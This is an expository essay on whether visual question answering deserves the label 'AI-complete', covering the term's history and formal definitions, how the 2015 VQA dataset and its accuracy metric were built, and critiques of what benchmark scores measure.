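# Visual question answering as an "AI-complete" task: the argument that it would drive progress, and how well it held

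## What "AI-complete" means and what visual question answering is

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns an answer, usually a word or two. The task combines two older branches of artificial intelligence, computer vision and natural language processing. Several groups had tried narrow versions of it before Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, turned it into a shared benchmark with about 760,000 questions, a public scoring server and a yearly contest. They also proposed it as a compelling "AI-complete" task, one that would draw on several fields at once and whose answers a program could score.

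AI researchers call a problem AI-complete when they think only a system with general, human-like intelligence could solve it, so a narrow method would not be enough. The label appeals to people proposing a research task because it implies that solving that task would require progress across the rest of AI. Whether visual question answering (VQA) deserved the label depends partly on the term's meaning, which has never been settled.

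### Where the term came from

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT for a time, probably coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. The evidence is a footnote in Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a survey of what AI programs might do for the study of international relations. Mallery described getting computers to understand text as AI-complete, and in the note he credited Montalvo with creating the word by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science. On this account, a problem is AI-complete if solving it is as hard as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. Mallery also thanked Montalvo for conversations, which supports the credit.

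Mallery expected language programs to improve in stages between 1988 and a full solution, with people having to rewrite less of a text at each stage before the machine could handle it. In his view, only the full solution was as hard as building a thinking machine.

Erik Mueller had already used the term in a 1987 doctoral dissertation on daydreaming and computation, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and said that a solution to any one problem in AI would lead to solutions to all the others. In 1991 Eric Raymond added the term to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In the current *AI-complete* entry, the definition amounts to "just too hard", and the two examples are a system that sees as well as a human and a system that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. The wording is almost the same as in 1991, though an editor has updated the date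 in "all attempts so far" to 2003 without changing the conclusion.

In 1992 a more respectable source, Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four whole areas as AI-complete: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Yampolskiy's 2012 conference paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes the reasons. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and that vision may need general intelligence if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough. But telling a cat from a dog is also interpreting an image, and it does not take general intelligence. VQA combines language understanding and vision, so whether it is AI-complete likewise depends on how broad the questions are.

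### What the analogy leaves out

NP-completeness is a concept from complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In Sudoku on grids of any size, for example, a finished grid is easy to check but may take very long to find. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, which is called a reduction. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to prove 21 problems NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others, because they could be translated into that problem and solved there.

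The informal use of "AI-complete" keeps the claim that solving one problem would solve the others, but drops the reductions needed to prove it. Mallery's report cites a 1985 proof by Chapman that a general form of planning is NP-complete. For language understanding, it has a plausible argument but no procedure for turning, say, a planning problem into a reading problem. This difference matters when a supposedly AI-complete problem is solved. Machine translation used to be a standard example, and large language models (the programs behind current chatbots) now translate well. If someone had proved a reduction from the other problems to translation, that success would have settled them too. Without such a proof, each of the others needed its own evidence.

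In the spring of 2007, members of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics tried to define "AI-complete". Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, called the term "imprecise but suggestive" and proposed a looser reading. A problem is AI-complete if the *methods* that produced a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that takes intelligence. The solver itself need not be useful for those other problems, whereas a true reduction would use it to solve them.

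John McCarthy (2007), who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, replied that the notion was worthwhile even though "no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. A machine that could do this, and could also find examples wherever a sentence asserts that something exists, could solve any problem that can be stated in that logic. McCarthy acknowledged that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can get every case right. Joe Shipman (2007) answered in the same thread that the candidate looks AI-*hard*, meaning at least as hard as everything that intelligence can do, but is AI-complete only if people can compute things that no machine can. If they cannot, the problem is beyond people too, so it is not among the problems that intelligence can solve,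 as the definition of AI-complete requires.

Chow's reading seems the most useful of these for judging a research task, because we can look at what happened to the methods, whereas no one is going to prove a theorem about visual question answering.

### Attempts at a formal definition

In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues needed a definition of an AI problem because they wanted to base CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, on unsolved ones. They defined an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers, and required that some fraction of humans can answer well enough. The problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find. Yampolskiy observes that this makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. It also means that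 a problem stops being hard once a program solves it, which suits CAPTCHAs but is odd for a mathematical class.

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, define a human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary abstract computer that can pass certain questions to a person and use the answers. In the simplest version, the person answers instantly and correctly. In others, the person takes time, is right only with some probability, or does better for a reward. The model lets them classify a problem by how much of the work the human does and how much the machine does. One of their aims was to measure progress across the whole field of AI, since existing measures covered one problem at a time.

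Yampolskiy's definition copies NP-completeness most closely. It starts from an imaginary "human oracle", a function that can answer whatever any human mind can answer. A problem C is AI-complete if

1. the human oracle can solve C, and
2. some quick (polynomial-time) procedure converts any other problem that the oracle can solve into C.

Yampolskiy first places the Turing test in the class. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Humans pass by definition, which meets the first condition. The test meets the second because the judge can write out any problem that a human can solve, send it as a question, and expect the correct solution in reply. A system that answers questions at human level could pass the Turing test, so question answering is AI-complete. Text-to-speech software turns any written question into a spoken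 one, so understanding speech is AI-complete too. Chess is not, because a chessboard is too small to encode arbitrary questions.

The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definitions. A test in which the judge may ask anything is as hard as the hardest thing the judge may ask. For question answering, Yampolskiy says the result holds only if a question may carry information from earlier ones, a condition that bears directly on VQA. Yampolskiy thought machines like IBM's Watson, which had just played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against human champions, could already handle isolated questions.

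VQA questions are isolated in this sense, but each comes with an image, which can contain a lot of information. For example, someone could photograph the transcript of a Turing test and ask what the next reply should be. A system that could answer *any* question about *any* image would therefore meet Yampolskiy's definition almost trivially. But the definitions apply to this unlimited task, whereas researchers train and score their systems on a finite list of questions that particular people wrote about particular photographs. No theorem connects the difficulty of the two tasks.

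### The task in 2015 and what came before it

Agrawal and colleagues collected their questions from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some are plain, like "How many slices of pizza are there?" Others require knowledge of the world, like "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", which a sensible person would answer by looking for glasses. The usual answer to "What is the mustache made of?" is hair, but the picture is supposed to show something else. Workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and each of 50,000 clip-art scenes. The team added the clip-art scenes so that researchers could work on reasoning without first solving how to recognize real objects.

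The idea of asking questions about pictures was older. VizWiz, from 2010, let blind people photograph something, ask about it, and get answers from paid workers online. No machine understood the pictures or the questions, so in Shahaf and Amir's terms, the human did nearly all the work. VizWiz showed that people had a use for the task, and Agrawal and colleagues cite blind users as one reason to automate it.

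In 2014, Mateusz Malinowski and Mario Fritz built a dataset of 1,449 images in which answers had to come from a closed list of 16 basic colors and 894 object categories. In 2015, Donald Geman and colleagues proposed a "visual Turing test" with 2,591 images and questions that a program generated by filling templates with objects, attributes and relationships from a fixed vocabulary. These restrictions make scoring simple but limit what a question can be about. Agrawal and colleagues removed the limits on questions and answers and used about a hundred times as many images. In the same months, another group gathered questions and answers in Chinese about the same collection of photographs, and a third automatically generated questions from captions about objects, counts, colors and locations. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, was a comparable proposal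 in language research.

### Some working vocabulary

A VQA system is a machine-learning model, so it learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers show it many images with questions and human answers, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers. They then score it on test data, a separate set of images and questions that they have kept away from the model. If the same photograph with the question "How many zebras are there?" appeared in both sets, a model could get it right by repeating the stored answer "2" instead of counting. Agrawal and colleagues used the existing split of Microsoft's COCO photo collection, with 123,287 images for training and for trial runs during development, and 81,434 for testing.

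A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, which let laboratories compare systems without sharing them. In visual question answering, the items are questions about the test images. In the main version of the task, a system gets full marks for an answer if at least three of ten people also gave it.

Benchmarks often come with a leaderboard, a public table of scores that changes as teams submit. Teams can cheat on a leaderboard, deliberately or not. If a team repeatedly makes random changes to its model and keeps those that raise its score, the model will eventually fit those particular test questions and little else. The VQA organizers therefore divided the test images into four parts. Teams could submit as often as they liked on the first part, for debugging. The second part determined the scores on the public leaderboard, and the third decided the contest. The organizers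 kept the results on the fourth part secret, and would investigate any method that did much better on the public part than on the secret one.

A score means little without a baseline, the result of some deliberately simple method. For VQA, the simplest is a program that answers "yes" to every question, which scored 29.66%. A score of 30% is therefore very poor, though someone who didn't know the baseline might take it as a sign of some understanding. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a model on the images alone, without the questions, and it scored slightly lower, at 28.13%.

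The "yes" program does as well as it does because some answers are more common than others. A language prior is the tendency of certain answers to go with certain wordings, whatever the image shows. For example, a program that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without using the image will usually be right, but not if the banana is green.

A shortcut is any regularity in the data that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Many shortcuts come from language priors, but they can also come from the image. For example, a model asked "What sport is being played?" about a photograph of a tennis court can answer "tennis" from the look of the court, without working out what the people are doing. That answer will nearly always be right, but it would be wrong for a photograph of a wedding on a tennis court.

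Researchers train a blind model, which gets the question but not the image, to measure how much of a score comes from the wording alone. Given "What is the color of the fire hydrant?", a blind model can answer "red". If most hydrants in the test photographs are red, it will usually be right and get the same credit for those answers as a model that used the image.

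## Why answering questions about images was said to need many abilities

In 2015 many researchers working on vision and language were excited about image captioning, in which a program writes a sentence describing a photograph. Some saw it as a step towards solving AI. Agrawal and colleagues were doubtful, because a program could write a passable caption from a rough idea of the scene plus statistics about which words tend to follow one another. They wanted a task that needs knowledge from more than one subfield of AI and has a well-defined quantitative metric, so that researchers can track progress. They proposed VQA because they thought it met both criteria.

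Others were already making a similar case. Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, presented their dataset of indoor photographs as a challenge of this kind, and in *Hard to Cheat* (2015) they explained why they preferred it to the ordinary Turing test. Human judges tend to read meaning into vague replies, so a program can get by on generic remarks, whereas a question about a picture requires a specific answer. Malinowski and Fritz also noticed that commonsense makes some questions much easier. For example, there are only a few likely answers to the question of which object on a table is used for cutting. They took this as a reason to give programs commonsense knowledge, but such knowledge can also let a program answer without looking at the picture.

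### The argument in steps

Agrawal and colleagues did not number their argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A task that pushes AI forward needs knowledge from several fields and a score that a program can compute.
2. The questions people freely ask about images call on many different abilities.
3. The answers are short (89% of those for photographs are a single word), so a program can compare them with human answers.
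4. General knowledge is not enough to answer the questions, and neither is a caption. One has to look at the image.
5. So a system that does well on the questions has the abilities, and rising scores show progress in them.
6. So a shared dataset and a yearly contest would push the field towards more general AI.

For step 2 they gave a list of abilities, each with an example:

- fine-grained recognition, or telling similar kinds of thing apart: "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?"
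- object detection, or finding the things in a picture: "How many bikes are there?"
- activity recognition: "Is this man crying?"
- knowledge-base reasoning, or combining the picture with stored facts: "Is this a vegetarian pizza?"
- commonsense reasoning: "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" and "Is this person expecting company?"

The labels are loose. The bikes question also requires counting, and the vegetarian pizza question could just as well be labeled commonsense. More importantly, each label describes how a person would probably answer the question. The labels don't establish whether a program has to answer it the same way, and step 5 depends on that.

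The abstract of "VQA: Visual Question Answering" claims only that a system that succeeds at the task "typically needs" more detailed understanding and more complex reasoning than one that writes generic captions. This is a much weaker claim than "AI-complete" in its older sense. Drawing on more than one field is also a weak criterion for AI-completeness, since a program that reads street signs aloud combines vision with speech synthesis without needing general intelligence.

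Six of the seven people behind the 2015 paper wrote a follow-up, *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). They added that the task must be easy to evaluate yet hard to solve, and that a program must not be able to solve it through "shortcuts" or "cheats". They also claimed more broadly that designing challenges that combine several senses is essential for "accelerating and measuring the progress of AI".

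They hedged this, however, by acknowledging that VQA might have unforeseen shortcomings and that someone might solve it without "true AI". In that case they hoped to keep updating the dataset, adding new questions and images as the old ones became too easy. The plan is sensible for a benchmark, but it does not fit the label "AI-complete" well. If a program without general intelligence can solve a task, the task was never AI-complete in Mallery's sense, and replacing its easy questions produces a different task. With this hedge, their claim is that a series of tests, revised by people who watch for shortcuts, will lead the field in the right direction.

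### Why they turned away from captioning

The first of Zitnick and colleagues' two complaints about captioning was that nobody knows how to grade a caption. Shown a picture of a man with a bottle of beer, one person writes "Man holding a beer" and another mentions a white T-shirt or black curly hair. Many readers prefer the detailed captions, but the details vary from writer to writer and people agree only on the short, plain ones, so people don't necessarily prefer the captions they tend to write.

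Automatic grading was worse. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, compared programs on several automatic metrics, including BLEU, which counts how many runs of one to four words a caption shares with human captions for the same picture. The best program scored 29.1 on BLEU, while captions written by people scored 21.7. A metric on which programs already outscore people is not much use for tracking progress towards human ability.

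The other complaint was that captioning might often be too easy, and here the evidence was a deliberately simple method that Devlin and colleagues had tested. It writes nothing. Given a new photograph, it

1. compares the photograph with 82,783 training images, using features from a neural network, and picks out the most similar ones, usually between 50 and 200;
2. collects the five human captions that come with each of those images;
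3. returns the caption that has most in common with the others, after discarding outliers.

Among the captions for a hundred photographs of a giraffe standing by a tree, one will probably suit another such photograph. Zitnick and colleagues report that human judges rated 21.6% of captions borrowed in this way as good as or better than a caption a person had written for the image. The leading methods, which composed their own sentences, reached 27.3%, but they often produced sentences identical to captions in the training data.

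The 27.3% matches the top result in the 2015 captioning contest, which *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail. Judges in that contest gave captions written by people 63.8%, so captioning was far from solved, and it is a little odd to call it too easy. But the borrowed captions do show that the best programs had barely improved on copying, so their good captions were poor evidence of understanding. Devlin and colleagues ran their own study with human judges and got higher numbers for both approaches, 27.6% for borrowing and 34.0% for a system that generated sentences. They concluded that people still preferred the generated captions by a significant margin. Borrowing did better (by BLEU) on photographs with many close matches in the training data, and worse on unusual ones.

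Zitnick and colleagues considered whether the problem came from the data, since the collection has so many similar pictures. They thought it did only in part, because photographs chosen at random from the web are also alike. People like to photograph the same things in the same way, so the same problem should turn up in any task that uses their photographs, including VQA.

One of the baselines in the 2015 VQA paper copies answers much as Devlin's method copies captions. For a new question, it finds the four most similar questions in the training data, chooses the one whose image looks most like the new image, and gives the most common answer to that question. This baseline scored 42.70%, against 57.75% for the paper's best model. Copying therefore scored about 74% as high as the best model in VQA, and about 79% as high as the leading methods in captioning. The scores measure different things,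 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that VQA was not much more resistant to copying than captioning, the task it replaced.

The advantage that VQA clearly had was in grading. Nobody has to judge the style of "yes" or "2".

### What people could answer without the picture

To support step 4, Agrawal and colleagues had people answer the questions with no image or caption, with a caption that someone had written for the image, and with the image itself. The scores below are percentages. The middle row comes from a smaller sample of 3,000 questions about 1,000 images.

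| What people had | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| Question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

People who see the image still score below 100%, mainly because they word their answers differently, and "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. Zitnick and colleagues give somewhat different totals for the three conditions (33%, 57% and 78%), but the pattern is the same.

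Answers are more accurate with the image than with only a caption, which is good evidence that the questions ask for more than captions contain. A caption mentions what its writer found worth saying, but a question can be about any detail, such as a clock on the back wall. This supports the claim that VQA needs more detailed vision than captioning does.

The gain from adding the image is harder to interpret. It shows that people need the image, but people who cannot see it have to guess from what they know about the world, whereas a trained program can also use the dataset's language priors. On the yes/no questions, a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81%, which is more than people scored without the image. Models trained without the images also beat people overall, with about 50% against 40.81%. The human score is therefore not an upper limit on what a program can get without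 the image, and Agrawal and colleagues had no other evidence that the limit was low.

### Commonsense and age

The 2015 team also wanted to know how many of the questions required common sense. For each of 10,000 questions, they asked ten workers whether it needed common sense and what the youngest age group that could answer it was.

For 47.43% of the questions, at least three of the ten workers said that commonsense was needed, so as many as seven may have said it was not. The share drops to 18.14% if at least six workers must agree. Averaged over all questions, 31% of the votes were for commonsense. In their survey *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) called the figures modest and concluded that most questions take little more than visual information. Yet the survey's introduction calls VQA "a truly AI-complete task", on the ground that it takes knowledge from more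 than one subfield. The two statements are consistent if "AI-complete" means only that a task takes such knowledge.

The need for commonsense varied a lot with the kind of question. The share of votes that commonsense was needed was about 13% for "What color" questions, 16% for "How many" questions, 45% for questions beginning "Is this", and 74% for "Why" questions.

The workers assigned 15.3% of the questions to children aged three or four and 39.7% to children aged five to eight, so they thought an eight-year-old could answer 55% of them. They assigned another 28.4% to ages nine to twelve, 11.2% to teenagers, and 5.5% to adults, including "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" Agrawal and colleagues were pleased by how well the questions spread over the age groups. In *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) found from the same annotations that more than 78% of the questions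 could be answered by people aged ten or younger, and took this as a sign that the vast majority need very little background knowledge.

These ages are guesses by online workers, most of whom probably know little about child development. Agrawal and colleagues say the order of the question types is more trustworthy than the ages, and Zitnick and colleagues do not claim that real toddlers would answer the toddler questions correctly.

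A question that a toddler can answer can still be hard for a machine. "Is this man wearing shoes?" is in the toddler group, but a program has to find the man, find his feet and recognize what is on them. Small children were much better at seeing than programs were in 2015. The best model's accuracy fell only from 61.07% on the toddler questions to 47.83% on the adult ones. So the ratings count against the claim that VQA tests knowledge and commonsense, but they do little to weaken the claim that it tests vision.

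Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years, on questions that needed an average age of 8.98. They say they averaged the questions' ages, weighted by the model's accuracy on each question. But a weighted average could hardly come out that low when accuracy differs so little between the age groups. They seem to have divided by the number of questions instead of the sum of the weights, which makes the result roughly the model's accuracy (about 53%) times 8.98. Calculated this way, a program that got a random 53% of the questions right would also have an estimated age of about 4.74, and an adult who got every question right would have an estimated age of about 9.

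### From the questions to the score

Even if step 2 is true and the questions together require every ability in the list, step 5 does not follow. If one question in a school exam is in French, a mark of 90% does not show that the student knows French. How much a high average shows about an ability depends on how many questions need it and how many points someone can get on those questions without it.

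The 2015 figures allow a rough calculation. Imagine a system that does as well as people on every question that takes no commonsense, and answers "yes" to all the rest. Take people's overall score of 83.30% for the questions it can handle, and 29.66%, the score of the program that always answers "yes", for the others:

- If commonsense questions are those that at least six of ten workers picked (18.14%), the system scores 0.8186 × 83.30 + 0.1814 × 29.66, or about 74%.
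- If three workers are enough (47.43%), it scores 0.5257 × 83.30 + 0.4743 × 29.66, or about 58%.

So on the stricter count, a system with no commonsense could come within ten points of people. The best model in the 2015 paper scored 57.75%, which such a system could reach on either count. The calculation assumes that "yes" is right equally often on questions that need commonsense and questions that don't. It is probably right more often on those that do, because several of the yes/no types, such as "Is this" and "Does", got more commonsense votes than average. That would raise the score of a system with no commonsense.

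Workers thought "Why" questions needed commonsense more than nearly any other type, and these questions make up 1.20% of the dataset. People who saw the image scored only 21.50% on them, presumably because a reason can be worded in many ways and answers are scored on matching wording. A system that failed every "Why" question would therefore lose about a quarter of a percentage point overall compared with people. The two criteria, that the task need many abilities and that it be easy to score automatically, conflict here. Automatic scoring works best when everyone gives the same short answer, and the questions that need the most thought tend not to have one.

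Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) argue in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* that open-ended tasks can test anything from spotting a large object to counting and reasoning about space, but that these skills are unevenly distributed, and a score that treats them all alike can hide how fragile a system is. They want tests to assess each skill separately and give confidence that a system is "right for the right reasons". They compare the systems of the time to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals from its handler and the audience.

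It is not always clear what counts as answering for the right reasons. A program might answer the 20/20 vision question by learning that glasses go with "no". A sceptic would call that a shortcut, while a defender could reply that people do much the same thing. The average score on the original questions cannot settle this. One way to find out is to change the picture, for example to a person holding glasses or wearing sunglasses, and see whether the answer still makes sense.

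### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the idea of a dataset that stands for a general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" have the same problem, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose what went into it.

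This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters (2025)* defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Construct validity includes content validity, meaning that the test covers all the important aspects of that phenomenon. The list of abilities with example questions is an incomplete argument for content validity, because it shows that the test includes some aspects but not that they have any weight in the overall score.

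Raji and colleagues base their case on two benchmarks, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They do not discuss VQA. They argue that developers of a real test of general abilities would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability. But the categories in ImageNet come from a dictionary-like database that other people had built for another purpose, and the developers of GLUE picked from 30 proposals after an informal survey of colleagues. A team then adds an average score and a contest, and the benchmark becomes a target for the whole field.

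They contrast this with the shared contests in speech recognition and machine translation that began in the 1980s with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Like VQA, these had public training data, competing teams and automatic scoring. But when the aim is to transcribe speech, a transcription score measures that directly, and nobody needs to infer a hidden ability from it. VQA also has a practical use in helping blind people, and Raji and colleagues would have less to object to if its developers had defended it only on that basis. Even then, as Agrawal and colleagues say, collecting questions from blind users would be useful.

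One defense of VQA is that its developers avoided an arbitrary choice of tasks by letting thousands of people ask whatever they liked. This is fair to an extent, but it means the habits of the people asking determine how much each ability counts toward the score. "How many" questions make up 10.28% of the dataset and "What color" questions 8.98%, and no theory of intelligence gives counting and color recognition those weights.

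A better reply is that a benchmark can speed up research without being a good measure of anything general. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and they accept that the current deep learning movement "would not have been possible without ImageNet". Their objection therefore applies much more to the "measuring" in Zitnick and colleagues' claim than to the "accelerating". They do warn that a popular test can narrow a field. Chess, they say, led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other approaches. Whether VQA did good or harm in this way is a historical question that no argument about validity can answer in advance.

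One empirical reply is that if scores on very different tests rise and fall together, each test might measure something general, however arbitrary its questions. Results from recent language models give this some support. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one number per model predicts its benchmark scores well, although it cannot fully describe the model.

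Relying on this shared factor has two problems. First, it may partly reflect release date, since newer models are better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. Zhu also found that several factors predicted the score on a left-out benchmark better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best, so the scores also reflect something more specific. Second, a general factor does not identify which ability a given test measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability did. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. If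 that is typical, a high score may well indicate a good model, but the benchmark's name is a poor guide to what the model is good at.

The other problem is that the reply works only for general models. The same language model can take a dozen tests, so we can see whether its scores are correlated. In 2015, researchers trained VQA systems on VQA questions, and the systems could do nothing else. A system's score might reflect general ability or a good fit to one dataset, and there were no other scores to show which.

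*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks (2026)* argues that to infer an ability from a score, researchers should first say how the ability relates to other abilities, then check whether scores on different tests follow that pattern. For VQA, someone might have predicted that a system that can tell whether a pizza is vegetarian can also identify its meat toppings, and that it will change its answer when somebody adds pepperoni. Agrawal and colleagues broke their scores down by question type, perceived age and answer, which is more than many benchmark developers do, but they made no predictions of this sort.

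## How the questions, the answers and the accuracy score were made

Paid workers wrote the questions and about ten million answers for VQA v1, the 2015 dataset, more or less following instructions from Agrawal and colleagues. The instructions and the scoring formula therefore determined what the test measured, including some things nobody intended it to measure.

### Writing the questions

The photographs came from COCO, a dataset of pictures selected to show several objects in a recognizable setting. Workers made the clip-art scenes by dragging animals, objects and paper-doll people with movable limbs onto a living room or park background.

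To get interesting questions, Agrawal and colleagues asked people in pilot studies for questions that would stump a toddler, an alien or a smart robot. The smart robot prompt produced the most varied questions. The final instructions describe a robot that can name and locate every object in a scene and recognize the type of place, people's expressions and poses, and the colors and textures of objects. They tell workers, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" and require a question that the robot probably could not answer but that "any human can easily answer" by looking at the picture.

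For each image, three workers wrote one question each. The second and third workers saw the earlier questions, with a note that a robot already knew the answers to them, so that they would ask about something else. The researchers warned that they would reject the work of anyone who repeated questions, asked generic ones, or asked ones that people could answer without seeing the image.

The instructions had a limited effect. The workers were told that the robot knew objects and colors, yet about one in eight of the questions about photographs begins with "What color" or "Is there". Workers saw only the earlier questions about the same picture, so different workers could still ask the same thing about different pictures. In *Visual Question Answering: Datasets, Algorithms, and Future Challenges*, a critical review of the field, Kafle and Kanan (2016) counted 73 copies of "What color are the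 trees?", and the most common answer was green for 70 of them.

The rule that a question must need the image worked better, at least for people, who scored about half as high without the pictures as with them. But the rule applies to single questions, so it cannot prevent patterns across thousands of them. "What color are the trees?" strictly needs the image, because some trees are red in autumn, but someone who has seen the other 72 answers can say "green" without looking and nearly always be right.

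### Writing the answers

Ten workers answered each question, and none of them had written it. The instructions were to use a brief phrase, to write plain "yes" or "no", to use digits for numbers, and to answer as most other people would. Workers also marked whether they thought their answer was correct. They agreed with each other more when they were more confident, but the scoring formula does not use confidence.

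The answers are very short. For photographs, 89.32% are one word, 6.91% are two words and 2.74% are three. The answer is "yes" or "no" for 38.37% of the questions and a number for another 12.31%. A person may have to reason quite a lot to arrive at "no", as Agrawal and colleagues point out, but short answers from a small set are easy to guess. The ten most common answers ("yes", "no", four colors and the numbers 1 to 4) make up about 51% of all the answers. In Visual Genome, another set of questions about photographs, which excludes yes/no questions, the ten most common make up only 13.07%.

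The concentration of answers also let models treat the "open-ended" task as a choice from a fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues found that the 1,000 most frequent answers covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and development data, so their models chose only from those 1,000. Most other teams did something similar. Such a model never composes an answer, and it always gets a question wrong if none of the ten people gave an answer on its list.

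The ten people who answered each question often disagreed. They gave 2.70 different answers on average, and all ten gave the same answer to only 35% of the questions, according to Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019), which covers about 15,000 questions from the dataset's second version and 30,000 from blind people, lists ambiguity, synonyms and different levels of detail as the most common reasons. Of these, only ambiguity reflects real doubt about what the question is asking. Synonyms and different levels of detail make the answers harder to mark.

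### From ten answers to a score

If n of the ten people gave the same answer as the system, the basic formula for VQA accuracy is

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

which is a third of a point for each match, up to a maximum of one point. The official evaluation code adds a step. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. Agrawal and colleagues did this to make the scores of machines consistent with those of people. Presumably they compared each person with the other nine, since everyone matches their own answer.

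Suppose two people answered "cubed" and the system does too. In two of the ten rounds, the code leaves out one of those two people, so one match remains and the score is 1/3. In the other eight rounds both remain, and the score is 2/3. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10, or 0.6. The same working gives the other values:

| People who gave the answer | Basic formula | Averaged over sets of nine |
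|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

An answer needs four matches for full marks, although people usually describe the rule as "three out of ten". Jolly and colleagues give the example of a question about how some vegetables are being cut. Four people wrote "diced", which earns 1. "Cubed" and "squares" had two votes each and earn 0.6, and "with knife" had one and earns 0.3. Any other answer earns nothing.

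Before comparing answers, the code puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes in contractions, and removes most other punctuation, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The answers must then match exactly, so "dog" and "dogs" are different answers.

Agrawal and colleagues gave no partial credit for related words because methods that do so tend to treat "left" and "right" as close, since people use them in similar sentences. Kafle and Kanan found the same fault in the measure that Malinowski and Fritz had used for their 2014 dataset, which scores two words by their distance in a dictionary-like hierarchy. It gives 0.91 to "black" when the right answer is "white". Ten human answers are a decent substitute for a list of synonyms, because a synonym counts if one of the ten people used it.

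The accuracy score works for questions with a one-word answer and gets worse as answers get longer. Kafle and Kanan report that ten people's answers to "Where is the dog?" for one photograph included "on floor", "floor", "by his food" and "near food bowl", so the best available score is 0.6, for "on floor". *Tackling VQA with Pretrained Foundation Models without Further Training* (2023) describes a system that answered "to keep warm" when asked why some people were wearing hats. It scored zero because none of the ten people had used those words, and "it is cold outside" would have scored zero for the same reason. Kafle and Kanan also found that on more than 59% of "Why" questions, fewer than three people gave the same answer, so no answer could get full marks.

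The formula sometimes gives a nonsensical answer a higher score than a sensible one. One worker asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?" about a picture of a woman doing a handstand. Five people answered "yes", and the other five each described the handstand in different words, so "yes" scores 1 and "handstand" scores 0.3.

The formula has the opposite problem on yes/no questions, where it is too generous. Kafle and Kanan found that on more than 13% of them, enough people gave each answer for both to get full marks. "Would you like to fly in that?", for example, split people six to four. Even if eight people say "yes" and two say "no", a system that says "no" gets 0.6. This helps explain why always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on yes/no questions. "Yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers, so if the ten people always agreed, the score would be about 59%. The other twelve points or so come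 from credit on questions where people disagreed.

Jolly and colleagues proposed dividing the votes for the system's answer by the votes for the most popular answer. "No" in the eight-to-two case would then earn 0.25. On VQA v1, this lowered the score of the system they tested only from 54.2% to 52.3%, so the original metric's generosity has little effect on the average, even though it matters a lot for some questions.

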